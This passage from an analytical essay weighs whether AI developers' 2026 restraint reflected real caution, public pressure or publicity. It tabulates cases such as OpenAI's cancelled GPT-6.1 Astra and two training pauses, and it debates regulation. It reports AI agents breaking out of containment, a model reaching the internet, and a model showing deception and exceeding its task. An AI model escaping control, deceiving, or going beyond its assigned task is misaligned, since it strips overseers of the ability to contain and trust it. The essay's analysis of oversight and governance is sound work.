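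The range is wide, but most of it is near or below the 2 percent that 3M and DuPont gave up, and those companies lost the sales permanently. OpenAI had several other products to sell in the meantime, including GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the cancelled generation.

The training pauses may have cost more. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The monitoring expense continues after the pause ends and brings the company little attention. Nolan reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. Companies that wanted only to look careful could have chosen less expensive measures.

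| Case | What the developer found | How long the restraint lasted | What it sold meanwhile | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Text that people could misuse | 9 months | Nothing | The full model |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A leap in hacking ability | About 2 months | Other Claude models | Fable 5, with safeguards |
| First training pause, summer 2026 | Agents had broken out | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Existing models | Training with more monitoring |
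| Astra, August 2026 | Possibly Critical hacking ability | 27 days | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra, with limits |
| Second training pause, September 2026 | A model had reached the internet | About 4 weeks | GPT-6 Astra and others | Training without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding its task | 17 to 47 days past the planned launch | GPT-6 Astra and others | GPT-6.2 Astra |

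The developer made the decision in every row. Apart from GPT-2, which had no market, every delay lasted at most about two months and ended either with a model at least as capable as the one that had caused the concern or with training resumed. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on November 30, is too recent to add to the table.

### Restraint, pressure or publicity

The simplest explanation is that the developers held back because they found something they thought was dangerous. The cancelled GPT-6.1 is the best evidence for this, because OpenAI had published unflattering test results for GPT-6 Astra and released it anyway, and could have done the same with GPT-6.1.

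Public pressure better explains the timing of the other decisions. A bill to require an "AI kill switch" entered Congress in July, and in early August the European Union gained the power to restrict models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). According to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies little more than a week before OpenAI's announcement of August 18 that the Senate would act if they did not slow down. The September pause came hours after an embarrassing disclosure. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, but admitted that the incident had made them more urgent.

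Restraint under pressure is still restraint, but its cause matters for forecasting. If pressure was the main cause, developers will be less careful when public attention fades or when only their own staff know about a fault. The GPT-6.1 Astra case isn't clear evidence either way, because the model's faults were exactly the kind the public was already angry about.

Other observers suspect that such restraint is motivated by publicity or convenience. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that in September, when Sam Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause, OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company gives up less by slowing down when it has no spare capacity to serve new customers. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar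 share offerings and seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety.

Jackson finds the publicity explanation weak because OpenAI cancelled the model on the eve of its annual developer conference, when talk of danger was already costing developers money, and because many people in the industry plainly believe in the danger. The compute shortage can't explain why OpenAI cancelled one particular model and then launched its replacement seven weeks later. Publicity probably influenced how the companies described their decisions more than what they decided.

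The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra should change a forecast only slightly, because the developer gave up so little that even an incautious one could have done the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster starts with a 70 percent chance that a developer would release a catastrophic model despite warnings. If that kind of developer would cancel a minor upgrade with a replacement on the way 80 percent of the time, and a cautious one would do so 90 percent of the time, the forecaster should multiply the odds of 2.33 by 0.8/0.9. That gives about 2.07, which lowers the estimate to 67 percent. If the developer had instead given up its only competitive model for a year, the two figures might be 10 and 70 percent, and the estimate would fall to 25 percent.

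A test that was expensive for the developer would involve holding back its best model for many months while a rival sold a better one. No case so far fits this description. OpenAI's slowdown in August came closest, since it delayed a major new model, but it lasted four weeks.

### Who should have made the decision

Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks the decision should never have been the company's to make. He argues that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models and had been slow to tell the people they affected. He also argues that any developer profits from having the best model on the market, and that even if OpenAI continues to behave well, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are behind and have more reason to take risks. Without a regulator that can assess and block models, in his view, the public has to rely on the good intentions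 of every company.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made a related complaint about the summer's training pauses. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just case-by-case decisions to slow down. OpenAI's internal arrangements give some support to both complaints. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily check, and the company could reorganise such a team whenever it liked.

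OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. On the day it cancelled the model, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would put the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed, as NASA's engineers needed in 1986. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and has not said who besides itself would judge them.

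Jackson's argument is persuasive about relying on companies, but it doesn't follow that a regulator would have made the same decision. In 1982 Johnson & Johnson was more cautious than the FDA and the FBI. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard OpenAI had set for itself, and in September no American law defined how much deception was too much. A regulator without such a standard might have approved the model, particularly since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. The best arrangement would let either the company or the regulator block a release, so that a company could still be stricter than the law.

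A veto over releases would also not have covered OpenAI's two training pauses that summer. Both followed failures to contain models inside the company, and neither involved a model that was ready to sell. A regulator could have ordered those pauses only if its powers began before release, as they would under the SAFE AI Act.
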